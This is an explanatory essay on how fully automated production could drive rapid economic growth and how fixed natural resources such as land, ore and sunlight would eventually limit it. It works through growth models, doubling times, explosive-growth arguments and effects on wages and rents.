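# Economic growth when machines replace human labour and only natural resources stay scarce

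## What the production loop is and how its speed is measured

If machines could do every task needed to produce goods, including making and repairing machines, the number of available workers would no longer limit physical production as it does today. Output could be used to build more machines, which would raise output again. The speed of this loop would depend on how long the whole stock of factories, machines and power plants takes to produce a second stock like itself. Production could keep growing until it reached the limits set by the Earth's supply of ore, fuel, land and sunlight.

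Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, in the 1930s, and John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy of that kind could expand. Both tools can be used to study a fully automated economy, a subject that progress in artificial intelligence has revived. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Full automation is an assumption here, not a prediction that it will happen or when.

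### From the mine to the factory and back

An iron mine sends ore to a steel mill, which also needs coal and electricity. A machinery plant uses the steel, together with electronics and plastics, to make excavators, lathes and robot arms. Some of the excavators go to the mine. Other machines go to a building site, where robots combine them with concrete and more steel into a new mill or power plant. When the new plants open, the next round of production starts with more capacity.

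The factories in this chain replicate as a set, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, and no single machine copies itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on self-expanding robot industry, contrasts this with the popular picture of the self-replicating robot. Because the factories depend on one another, a shortage anywhere in the set, for instance of machine tools, holds up the rest.

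Only part of what the economy makes goes back into production. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, sorts output by where it ends up: steel is used up in making a car, a new truck replaces a retired one, a household eats the food it buys, and a lathe goes onto a factory floor that had none before. Only the lathe adds to the economy's capacity. The reinvestment share, which economists call the savings rate, is the fraction of output that people use to build capital (durable things used to produce other things) instead of consuming it.

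That share is low today. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US consumes about four-fifths of its output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly reports from the national accounts that gross private investment is about 18% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and that structures, equipment and housing take about 13%.

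Binder's explanation is that more investment would be pointless, because a new factory without workers produces nothing and nobody would be free to use the extra machines it was supposed to make. If a country doubled its factories overnight and kept the same workforce, roughly half of them would stand idle. Mass-produced robots remove this obstacle, since the economy can then build workers along with factories. People would still want to consume part of the output. How much they consume is a matter of choice and politics, and cannot be determined from production data.

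### What the premise requires

The premise covers only the production of goods, so mining, construction, machining, assembly, transport and power generation must run without people. Binder points out that whether machines can also replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast the machine economy can copy itself.

Within that territory, though, "every" is a strict requirement. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec models tasks that consist of several interdependent steps. Automating some of the steps raises the demand for human work in the others, and the scarcity of that work holds back the whole economy until machines can do all the steps. Jones and Tonetti find a related pattern in past data, where most of the gain came from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines on tasks already automated. They calculate that if the private business sector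 had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while its machines kept improving, about 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 (the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain) would have been lost.

Binder thinks a small remainder of human tasks would matter less than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twenty-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short again. This assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining task. If it takes years to learn, labour would run short sooner.

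As of August 2026 the premise was far from true, and nobody had a machine workforce that could open a mine or build a factory unaided. Binder expects very fast growth once the premise holds, but judges that current AI systems are not close to doing people's work at a competitive cost. He reports that language models can run robot arms and fly drones, and that robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for half a century, but engineers had to program each motion in advance, at great cost. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. Forethought estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

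### Inputs that reinvestment can multiply

An accumulable input is one that people can increase by reinvesting output, such as lathes, power plants or computer chips. Human labour is not accumulable, because using more steel and electricity does not produce more adult workers. Full automation makes labour accumulable too, since industry can produce robot bodies and the computing hardware that controls them, but leaves the rest of the classification unchanged.

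The amounts of land, ore and sunlight do not increase. Mines, including their shafts, trucks and crushers, are capital, and the economy can build any number of them, but the copper in the ground is not capital, and a second mine on the same deposit only empties it sooner.

Natural resources that reinvestment cannot multiply are either stocks or flows. Oil and ore are stock resources, finite deposits that extraction depletes. Sunlight is a flow resource, which arrives at a fixed rate regardless of past use. A growing economy can use up a stock quickly or slowly, but it can use more of a flow only by taking a larger share, until it takes all it can reach.

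Stock resources also differ in whether they can be reused after extraction, as copper can be in new products. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use in buildings and equipment, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Most oil, by contrast, has been burned in vehicles and heating systems, and only a fraction went into building what now exists. Burned oil cannot be reused, so an economy that runs on oil needs new supplies just to maintain its output.

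### Converting a growth rate into a doubling time

Work on this subject usually states growth as a continuous rate, meaning that growth compounds at every instant and not once a year. With a continuous rate g per year, output after t years is e^(gt) times its starting level, where e is about 2.718. Two conversions follow:

growth over one year = e^g − 1

doubling time = 0.693 / g

The main worked case in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that plants run around the clock, all output is available for reinvestment, and technology stays as it is apart from the automation itself. The rate is then 0.59 a year. Since e^0.59 is 1.80, output grows by 80% in a year, and it doubles in 0.693 / 0.59 = 1.2 years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years.

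| Continuous rate per year | Growth over one year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 0.10 | 11% | 6.9 years | 2.7 times |
| 0.30 | 35% | 2.3 years | 20 times |
| 0.59 | 80% | 1.2 years | 365 times |
| 0.693 | 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The continuous rate and the yearly percentage are nearly equal when growth is slow, so the distinction seldom comes up in economic news, but confusing them causes errors when growth is fast. For example, an economy that grows by 59% over a year has a continuous rate of 46% a year and takes a year and a half to double.

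The last column assumes that the starting rate holds for the whole decade, but a high starting rate does not show that the rate can last.

### Limits on speed and limits on size

Some constraints cap the growth rate no matter how small the economy is, while others have no effect on it at first and stop growth only once the economy reaches a certain size.

Energy payback time, the time an energy system takes to deliver the energy used to build it, also caps the growth rate. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a hypothetical solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, and everything else were free, each panel would supply enough energy for only a tenth of a new one per day. The continuous growth rate therefore cannot exceed one divided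 by the payback time, here 0.1 a day, and the doubling time cannot fall below about seven days. For current utility-scale solar panels, the same post derives a payback time of about 1.6 years from American production data, which caps growth at 0.64 a year. This cap does not depend on the total sunlight reaching the Earth or the amount of empty desert available for panels.

The post estimates copper needs by sketching a lightweight solar power system, which uses some technology that industry has not yet deployed at scale. Supplying the world's present 18 terawatts (trillion watts) with this system would take about 16 million tonnes of copper, against known reserves of 980 million, so copper would not run short in the early doublings. Covering all land with the system, to produce 6,000 terawatts, would take over five times the known reserves.

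A stock resource can act in both ways, usually one after the other. Miners tend to take the best deposits first. As ore grades fall and wells get deeper, each tonne requires more machinery, so capital intensity (the value of capital needed per unit of yearly output) rises in mining. The loop therefore slows well before the deposit is empty. How much it slows depends on the share of the economy's capital used to extract that resource.

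Fast growth also changes how long a size limit stays out of sight. Carl Shulman, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview, puts the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts. Capturing 5% of it would give some 550 times the present 18 terawatts, or about nine doublings. At 2% a year, nine doublings take more than three centuries. At 0.59 a year they take under eleven years. And if the true ceiling were twice as high, the economy would reach it only fourteen months later. For anyone trying to date the end of such growth, then, the rate matters far more than an exact figure for the ceiling. (Sunlight may not even be the ceiling that counts. Shulman's interview also treats the Earth's limited ability to shed waste heat as a bound on the economy's final size.)

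### Why several authors count goods and not GDP

All these rates must be measured for some quantity. The obvious candidate is real GDP, the market value of final goods and services adjusted for price changes. It works well enough when relative prices change slowly. Under full automation they would change quickly, and the measured growth rate would depend heavily on which year's prices the statistician used.

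The essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* shows this with an economy that produces only apples and brass. In the first year it makes three units of each, and each unit costs $1. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and brass output rises to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same. At the old prices, total output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, the same quantities are worth $3.30 and $4.50, a rise of only 36%, because the 12 extra units of brass add just $1.20.

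Since 1996, US statisticians have used a compromise that links neighbouring years in a chain and averages the two calculations for each link, which would give roughly a doubling in this example. According to the essay, chaining corrects some of the fault, but over long periods real GDP still mostly tracks the goods whose production has changed least.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, raw computing capacity by over 200%, and AI output adjusted for quality by over 2,000%. These rates imply doubling times of just under ten months, eight months and three months for the same industry in the same two years. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) reproduces the accounting reason why so little of this growth appears in GDP. The price of a given level of AI capability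 falls almost as fast as the adjusted output rises, so revenue grows only moderately. The semiconductor industry followed the same pattern for decades.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth. In standard models, full automation speeds up GDP growth, but *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation* points out that even this result can fail once the models allow for new goods. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, also considers world GDP overrated as a measure of how much AI has changed things.

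Binder therefore does not convert his results into GDP. He measures physical output, partly because the prices would be meaningless and partly because military strength, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built. One difficulty is that nobody can add tonnes of steel to kilowatt-hours, and the tables he works from record purchases in dollars. This difficulty disappears under balanced growth, where every industry expands at the same rate. If steel, electricity and machinery all double in a year, total output doubles whatever weight each is given. The maximum growth rate is the fastest balanced growth that a set of production methods allows when all output is reinvested, so it does not depend on the weights either.

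Balanced growth is a poor description of the first years after automation, when the economy would still be shifting from consumer goods towards machinery and metals. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore tracks industries separately instead of giving one date at which "the economy" doubles. It treats energy production as the best proxy for overall size, because everything else requires energy. Forethought counts robots and other machines that do physical work, and notes that the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Robots are still so few that their number could double several times before steel or electricity output changed much, so early on their doubling time is a poor guide to that of the wider economy.

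## Growth models in which machines replace workers

### Why more machines stop helping a fixed workforce

Most growth theory starts from the Solow model, in which capital and labour produce output together, people reinvest a constant share of it, and a constant fraction of the capital wears out every year. Let Y be yearly output, K capital, L the number of workers, s the reinvestment share and d the depreciation rate (the fraction of capital that wears out in a year). Then

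Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

change in K per year = sY − dK

The exponent α equals capital's share of income, about a third at present. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, for want of workers to run the extra machines. Dividing the second line by K gives

growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − d

Each doubling of capital lowers output per unit of capital, Y/K, by 37%, while the depreciation rate, d, stays the same. Eventually everything people reinvest goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops.

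In a hypothetical economy, yearly output starts at half the value of capital, 8% of capital wears out each year, and people reinvest 20% of output. Capital grows by 2% a year at first. Growth ends when output per unit of capital has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, by which time capital is 40% larger than at the start and output only 12% larger. If people reinvest 80% instead, capital grows by 32% a year at first and ends up eleven times as large, but output reaches only 2.2 times its original level.

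Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek. In their models, automating part of the work also makes workers more productive, because people then concentrate on the remaining tasks. That can raise growth, but scarce human labour still limits it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a growing but incomplete automation of cognitive work up to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth.

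### When capital does the work of labour

Under full automation, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Here A is output per unit of capital, the inverse of capital intensity. Putting this into the equation for capital gives

growth = sA − d

K no longer appears on the right-hand side, so growth does not slow as capital accumulates. In the invented economy, with A at 0.5 and d at 0.08, reinvesting 20% of output gives 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.02, or 2% growth a year for as long as the assumptions hold. Reinvesting 80% gives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.32, or 32% a year. Quadrupling reinvestment raises growth sixteenfold because the first 16% of output only replaces capital that wears out. If people reinvested everything, growth would be 42% a year, the maximum for this single-good economy.

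Full automation removes the reason for growth to stop, but it doesn't by itself make growth fast. At a reinvestment share of 20%, this economy grows no faster than rich countries do today. The growth rate depends on A, which Trammell and Korinek describe as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, and on how much of the output people are willing to reinvest.

If people go on working in this model, output is AK + BL, where B is what each worker adds, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as K grows. The capital stock can grow at the same rate, sA − d, even if machines don't replace people everywhere. In one case that Trammell and Korinek review, machines need no human help to make more machines, but consumer goods still require both capital and labour. If a 1% rise in capital raises consumption by a third of a percent, capital growth of 32% a year raises consumption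 by about 11% a year. But if consumer goods need labour in a more rigid proportion, consumption stays tied to the workers' productivity, however many machines there are.

Firms would also have to find it worthwhile to build such machines. In another model in the review, a robot worker is worth buying once the wage it saves gives a better return on its price than ordinary equipment does. Since wages rise with technical progress, robots eventually become worth buying even if their price never falls, provided that somebody can build one that does all the work at some price.

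The reinvestment share is harder to predict. Full automation would raise the return on capital, which might lead people to save more, or to save less because they would need less saving for a comfortable future. It would also move income from workers to owners of capital. This could raise the share, because people who live on wages save less than people who live on capital income, but it would lower the share if most of the capital belonged to retirees who were spending it.

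Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the period before automation is complete, when workers' savings still fund some of the new machines. If automation shrinks wages too early, it can reduce the saving that funds further automation. They define "breakaway" as the point where saving from the income of physical capital and artificial labour (AI and robots that do people's work but belong to owners, like other capital) covers all the investment that further automation needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an economy produces 100 a year and needs 15 of investment, and that owners save a fifth of their income. If owners earn 50, they save 10, and workers must supply the other 5. Once owners earn 75, they save the full 15, and the economy no longer needs workers' saving.

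Automating another task can therefore bring breakaway closer even if it slightly lowers output, because it shifts income to the people whose saving funds the machines. This result depends on Edhan and Hellman's assumption that owners don't change their saving rate as they grow richer. It also adds a condition missing from the AK equation, where the saving rate s is a single number. During the transition, s depends on who receives the income.

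### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), put numbers on the transition with a modified Solow model. It has human labour, ordinary computers, all other capital and, once computers are cheap enough, machines that can take over any human job. Computer prices fall at a steady rate. Hanson assumed that capital never wears out and that people can build it instantly, and also that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. His growth equation, in words, is

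growth = (general technical progress + labour's share × population growth + computers' share × yearly fall in computer prices) / (1 − other capital's share − computers' share)

He set human labour's share of income at 25%, other capital's at 50% and computers' at 2%. He assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 35% a year. These values give economic growth of 4.3% a year, close to the world economy's rate in the decades before he wrote. When machines take over human jobs, labour's 25% moves to the computers' share and growth rises to 45% a year, which cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 18 months.

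Most of that jump comes from falling computer prices, which account for nine-tenths of the numerator in the second calculation. If prices stopped falling, the same equation would give 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, no more than before machine intelligence. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so in his model machines that copy themselves at a constant price don't produce rapid growth. The AK model's growth comes from assuming instead that doubling the machines doubles the output.

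Hanson called his parameters conservative, and in some respects they are. Raising the shares by a fifth, while lowering general progress to keep the starting rate the same, cuts the doubling time to under six months. But he ignored depreciation and building time, which would slow growth. When he assumed that people insist on human service in some jobs, so that labour keeps 5% of output, the doubling time rose from 18 months to 27.

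### When growth itself speeds up

So far, technology (A) has either been constant or improved on a fixed schedule. If a larger economy also has better methods, growth raises A, which in turn raises growth.

Suppose that the growth rate starts at 0.6 a year and doubles with every three doublings of output. The figures are only an illustration, and how fast producers really learn is a question for factory data. Measure output so that it starts at 1. Three doublings multiply it by eight, and the cube root of eight is two, so the rule is

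growth rate = 0.6 × Y^(1/3)

We can solve this by tracking 1/Y^(1/3), which starts at 1 and shrinks as output grows. Its proportional rate of decline is a third of output's growth rate, or 0.2 × Y^(1/3). Multiplying that rate by 1/Y^(1/3) cancels the Y, so 1/Y^(1/3) falls by 0.2 every year and reaches zero after five years, when Y becomes infinite. Output after t years is Y = 1 / (1 − 0.2t)^3.

| Years elapsed | Growth rate per year | Doubling time at that rate | Output | Output if growth had stayed at 0.6 |
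|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 14 months | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 7 months | 8 | 4.5 |
| 3.75 | 2.4 | 3.5 months | 64 | 9.5 |
| 4.375 | 4.8 | 7.5 weeks | 512 | 14 |

Each set of three doublings takes half as long as the set before, so the total time, 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 years and so on, adds up to five years. Output would then be infinite, which is impossible in a physical economy, so the rule must break down within five years. Eight weeks before the five years are up, output would be doubling every 13 days, and the economy would be about 33,000 times its original size. Well before then, construction times and supplies of energy and materials, which the equation leaves out, would determine how fast the economy grew. The infinite result can't be used to predict what happens when the rule breaks down.

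Growth also accelerates if A improves at a steady rate regardless of the size of the economy, but output never becomes infinite in finite time. Economists call this double-exponential growth, and they call growth hyperbolic when output does become infinite in finite time. If A improves by 2% a year, the growth rate takes about 35 years to rise from 0.6 to 1.2 (ignoring depreciation), compared with two and a half years under the rule above.

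The kind of acceleration depends partly on research. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort in the American economy eventually raises productivity by about 25%, a factor of 2^0.32. If doubling the machines also doubles output at given productivity, then doubling both machines and research multiplies output by about 2.5, and the next doubling comes sooner. A scarce input such as land could make output rise less than proportionally with capital, as capital to a power β below 1. Growth is still hyperbolic if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68.

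Trammell and Korinek likewise find hyperbolic growth when machines take over both production and research, unless something limits the speed of research, such as experiments that can only run one after another. Most of the acceleration in these models comes from machines building more machines, since automating research alone does much less on the same estimates. If production still needs people, long-run productivity growth rises only from a third to a half of the population growth rate, although there could be a burst of faster progress first.

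Learning from production has a similar effect. When Hanson let technology improve with experience, shifting less than one percentage point of output from people to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Shifting another tenth of a point left the equation with no steady growth rate. This result is too sensitive to be a good basis for a numerical forecast, and Hanson used fixed rates of progress for his main estimates.

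Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, attribute improvements in machines to data. Performing a task generates data that make machines better at that task. As machines improve, they take over more tasks and become more productive at those they already do. With a fixed stock of capital, this process never quite finishes, because people keep some tasks that machines could do but that labour does more cheaply. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time, so the decline eventually becomes very slow. For example, if the share were 10% after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would reach 1% only after a century.

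If people can reinvest output in more capital, output in the same model becomes infinite at a finite date, even if returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. Growth can therefore take off before full automation, which accumulating capital helps to bring about. This result assumes that data never go out of date and that machine productivity rises without limit as data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues base the link between data and productivity on measurements of how AI models' errors shrink with more training data, and they call the step from errors to economic productivity a substantial assumption.

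### The case for growth ten times today's rate

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They call growth explosive in any year when gross world product, the world's total GDP, exceeds its previous peak by 30%. One of their three arguments that AI could cause such growth is that research can produce hyperbolic growth.

Their second argument needs no technical progress at all. It treats an AI system that does one person's work as something the economy can buy, and asks how cheap it must be for growth to reach 30%. Using American figures for output, capital and employment, they derive

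highest affordable cost per worker = $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate the actual cost from computing hardware. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, the hardware costs about $15,000, and a reinvestment share of 20% is enough, which is ordinary for a Western country. Depreciation of 30% a year would double that share to 40%. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, which is also within the range of expert estimates, the hardware costs $150,000 and people would have to reinvest everything.

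These costs cover the computer but not the robot, which matters a good deal for mines and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu mention about $100,000 for an industrial robot system but exclude it because mass production could make robots far cheaper. On their formula, adding $100,000 to the $15,000 raises the required reinvestment share from 20% to 83%. Adding instead a $13,500 humanoid robot, if it could do the work, raises the share to about 31%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the price of robots.

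They also test what happens when investment responds slowly to saving. If the delay in years is about one divided by the growth rate, growth falls to 62% of its rate without the delay. They consider this reduction minor compared with their other uncertainties. That is true for an economy that would otherwise grow at 100% a year, but one that would otherwise just reach 30% would grow at about 19%, well below their threshold.

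The third argument concerns a one-time rise in output. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of all tasks in unlimited amounts, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Workers who move into the remaining tenth can do ten times as much of it, and the abundance of the other tasks partly compensates for the scarcity that remains. Output rises 100-fold, which means growth of 30% a year or more if the rise takes less than about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least because it relies heavily on the assumption that AI can do its tasks in unlimited amounts. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

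Against these arguments they set nine objections and give each a rough probability of preventing explosive growth. Five get "unlikely", which they define as 10% to 33%:

- Governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the economic and military rewards to make this difficult to sustain, and note that Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad between the 1780s and the 1840s.
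- Inputs that reinvestment cannot multiply might run short too soon.
- Automation might take so long that even an enormous rise in output would be gradual. A 10,000-fold increase over 80 years averages only 12% a year. Their answer is that the last tasks are the worst bottlenecks, so much of the growth would come in a rush at the end.
- AI might be too unreliable to use without human supervision. If that left a quarter of all tasks to people and tasks were very hard to substitute for one another, they concede that it could block explosive growth.
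- Official statistics might fail to record the growth.

The other four are "very unlikely", meaning a 1% to 10% chance: that research proves harder than expected, that people insist on goods and services from other people, that AI, like earlier inventions, leaves the growth trend unchanged, and that fundamental physical limits constrain growth early.

Nine small probabilities add up. Taking the middle of each range and treating the objections as independent leaves only about a 24% chance that none of them succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu reject that calculation because the objections share causes. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, for example, it will help with most bottlenecks at once, and if it disappoints, several objections will succeed together. Allowing for this, they judge explosive growth by 2100 "about as likely as not", a range of 33% to 66%, given AI that can do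 nearly all work. They regard anything under 20% as unreasonably low. How far the correlation raises the odds is a matter of judgement, and their conclusion depends on it. (In their introduction they give about even odds for automation and explosive growth both happening this century. That fits with the conditional estimate only if such AI is itself quite likely to arrive.)

They also advise against high confidence in either direction, because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, since nearly all of them assume that labour becomes something that can be accumulated, like capital. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour still complement each other and that growth is not rising. One of them also examined the supply chains for robots and computers and found little sign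 that machines were driving their own expansion.

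## Growth models in which one input stays scarce

Growth never slows in the AK model because capital is the only input. Real machines also need land, sunlight, ore and fuel, which reinvestment cannot multiply. Suppose production uses a resource that arrives at a fixed rate of R units a year. The simplest equation with both inputs is

Y = A × K^(1−v) × R^v

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponent v equals the resource's share of income, so if v is 0.1, the resource's owners collect a tenth of all output as rent. Dividing by K gives output per unit of capital:

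Y/K = A × (R/K)^v

Since R is fixed, each doubling of capital multiplies output per unit of capital by 2^(−v). If v is 0.1, each doubling lowers output per unit of capital by about 7%, and ten doublings halve it. The table applies this to the invented economy used earlier, in which output starts at half the value of capital, 8% of capital wears out each year and people reinvest 80% of output.

| Resource's share of income (v) | Output per unit of capital after ten doublings of capital | Growth of capital at that point | Years to get there | Doublings of capital before growth stops |
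|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of its start | 32% a year | 22 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 71% | 20% a year | 27 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 12% a year | 36 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | growth has already stopped | never | under 8 |

Growth falls faster than output per unit of capital because machines wear out at the same rate as before. Even so, this equation allows an enormous expansion when the resource earns 5% or 10% of income.

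Technical progress can keep growth from stopping. If A improves at rate p a year, output and capital eventually grow at the same rate g. The production equation then gives g = p + (1−v) × g, so g = p/v. Progress of 1% a year therefore sustains growth of 20% a year if v is 0.05, 10% if v is 0.1, and 3.3% if v is 0.3.

### When capital is a poor substitute

All of this relies on a convenient property of the Cobb-Douglas equation, which is that the resource's share of income stays at v however scarce the resource becomes. That happens only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is exactly 1. The constant-elasticity form allows other values. Write σ for the elasticity, c for the resource's share of costs today, and q for (1−σ)/σ. With output, capital and the resource all measured relative to their present levels,

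Y = [(1−c) × K^(−q) + c × R^(−q)]^(−1/q)

If σ is below 1, q is positive, and the capital term shrinks towards zero as K grows. With R still at 1, only c remains inside the brackets, so output can never exceed

ceiling = c^(−1/q) = c^(σ/(σ−1))

The resource's share of costs meanwhile rises as c × Y^q, reaching 100% at the ceiling. For a resource that takes 5% of costs today:

| Elasticity (σ) | Highest possible output, relative to today | Doublings of output | Resource's cost share once output has doubled |
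|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 4.3 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times | 17 | 6% |

These three economies look the same in today's accounts, yet their ceilings differ by a factor of nearly 60,000. A small cost share therefore does not by itself prove that a resource won't limit growth. The share reflects what the resource costs at its present abundance, and is a poor guide to what would happen if everything else became a hundred times more plentiful.

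Growth would stop somewhat below the ceiling, because the last increases in output require huge amounts of capital, which then has to be replaced as it wears out. In the invented economy, with σ at 0.5 and 80% of output reinvested, output stops growing at 16 times its starting level, compared with a ceiling of 20 times.

US data on computers, an input that has become abundant, fit an elasticity of substitution below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in the private business sector rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. If computers had been a good substitute for everything else, their share should have risen. These data cover only one input in one country and provide no estimate for land or minerals.

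Binder argues that because mining makes up only about 1% of output, even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth. This reasoning holds for ore that miners can still extract by spending more. If every tonne cost ten times as much and nobody used less, mining would take about 9% of total costs. The reasoning doesn't apply to a resource whose supply no amount of spending can increase. If such a resource had a 1% share, output could grow at most 100-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and less than five-fold with an elasticity of 0.25.

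Substitution also takes time. Engineers can replace copper with aluminium in many uses, but they have to redesign the products and the factories that make them. The elasticity is therefore likely to be higher over twenty years than over two, and an economy that doubles every year may run into shortages before the redesign is finished. Technology that gets more out of each unit of the resource raises the ceiling only in proportion, so if the resource becomes 2% more productive each year, the ceiling rises by 2% a year, without the multiplication by 1/v in the Cobb-Douglas equation.

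Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate how likely a new bottleneck to growth is. Economic growth has sped up about thirty-fold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck since then, the slow growth of population. Applying a simple statistical rule to that record gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. They settle on a lower probability, partly because increasing labour and capital together still seems to raise output almost in proportion. However, one past bottleneck is very little evidence, and the evidence on returns comes from economies where land and energy were not yet limiting output.

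### Resources that run out

An economy can run indefinitely on a stock resource such as oil only if its yearly use of that resource falls towards zero. Three papers from 1974 show when capital can make up for this decline: *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources* by Robert Solow, and *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* by Joseph Stiglitz.

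Dasgupta and Heal showed that production can continue without the resource if the elasticity of substitution between it and capital is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, each unit of the resource can support only a limited amount of output, however much capital is used with it. Without technical progress, a finite stock can then support only a finite total of output over all time. Suppose a stock would last 50 years at today's rate of use, the resource accounts for 5% of costs and the elasticity is 0.5. By the ceiling above, output per unit of the resource can rise at most 20-fold, so total future output cannot exceed 50 × 20, or 1,000 times this year's. An economy whose output doubled every year would produce that much in less than ten years.

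Solow asked whether a constant population could keep consumption constant forever without technical progress. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, it can if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's.

Suppose people add the same amount of capital every year and cut their use of the resource just enough to keep output level. If v is 0.1, doubling capital lets them cut yearly use to 1/512. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so it uses 1/256 as much of the resource in total. These totals add up to a finite amount, so any stock can sustain a low enough level of output forever. If v is 0.5, doubling capital only lets them halve yearly use. Since each doubling takes twice as long, it uses as much of the resource as the last, and no finite stock is enough.

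Full automation makes Solow's condition easier to meet, because capital's exponent then includes labour's. But Solow assumed that capital doesn't wear out. If 8% of capital wears out each year, output must be at least 8% of the capital stock to replace what is lost. By the equation for Y/K, that requires a minimum amount of the resource per unit of capital every year. Building more capital therefore raises the need for the resource, which eventually runs out.

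Stiglitz added technical progress, which can solve both problems. In the two-input model, suppose A improves at a rate p and people use up a constant fraction x of the remaining stock each year. Long-run growth is then p/v − x, by the same steps as before. With progress of 1% a year, v at 0.1 and 2% of the stock used each year, output can grow by 8% a year forever. This again requires an elasticity of at least 1.

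All these results concern resources that are used up. A metal that industry recycles well limits how large the capital stock can be more than how long it can operate.

### What happens to wages and rents

Once machines can replace labour, the owners of whatever remains scarce hold the bargaining position that workers have now. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) add a factor in fixed supply to a model in which machines gradually take over tasks. They count land, space, minerals and solar radiation as fixed. Chips and chip factories may be the first bottleneck, but they are capital, so more can be produced.

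In the model, people choose how much to invest. Without the fixed factor, the economy grows by 18% a year once machines can do everything. With the fixed factor, and if technology otherwise stays constant, each additional machine earns less than the last. People stop adding machines when the yearly return on one falls to 14%, which just covers wear (10%) and their preference for consuming sooner (4%). From then on they only replace worn-out machines, and output stagnates.

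Once machines can do all the work that people do, wages fall with the return on machines, because a worker is worth no more than a machine that can do the same work. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's main simulations, the wage in a fully automated economy is 0.5 units of output a year without a fixed factor, and eventually 0.14 with one.

The fixed factor hurts workers even when automation is never complete, because it holds back the investment that would keep them in demand. In one scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so people always have some tasks left. Without a fixed factor, capital accumulates fast enough to keep labour scarce, and wages rise forever. When Korinek and Suh give the fixed factor a 10% share, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years.

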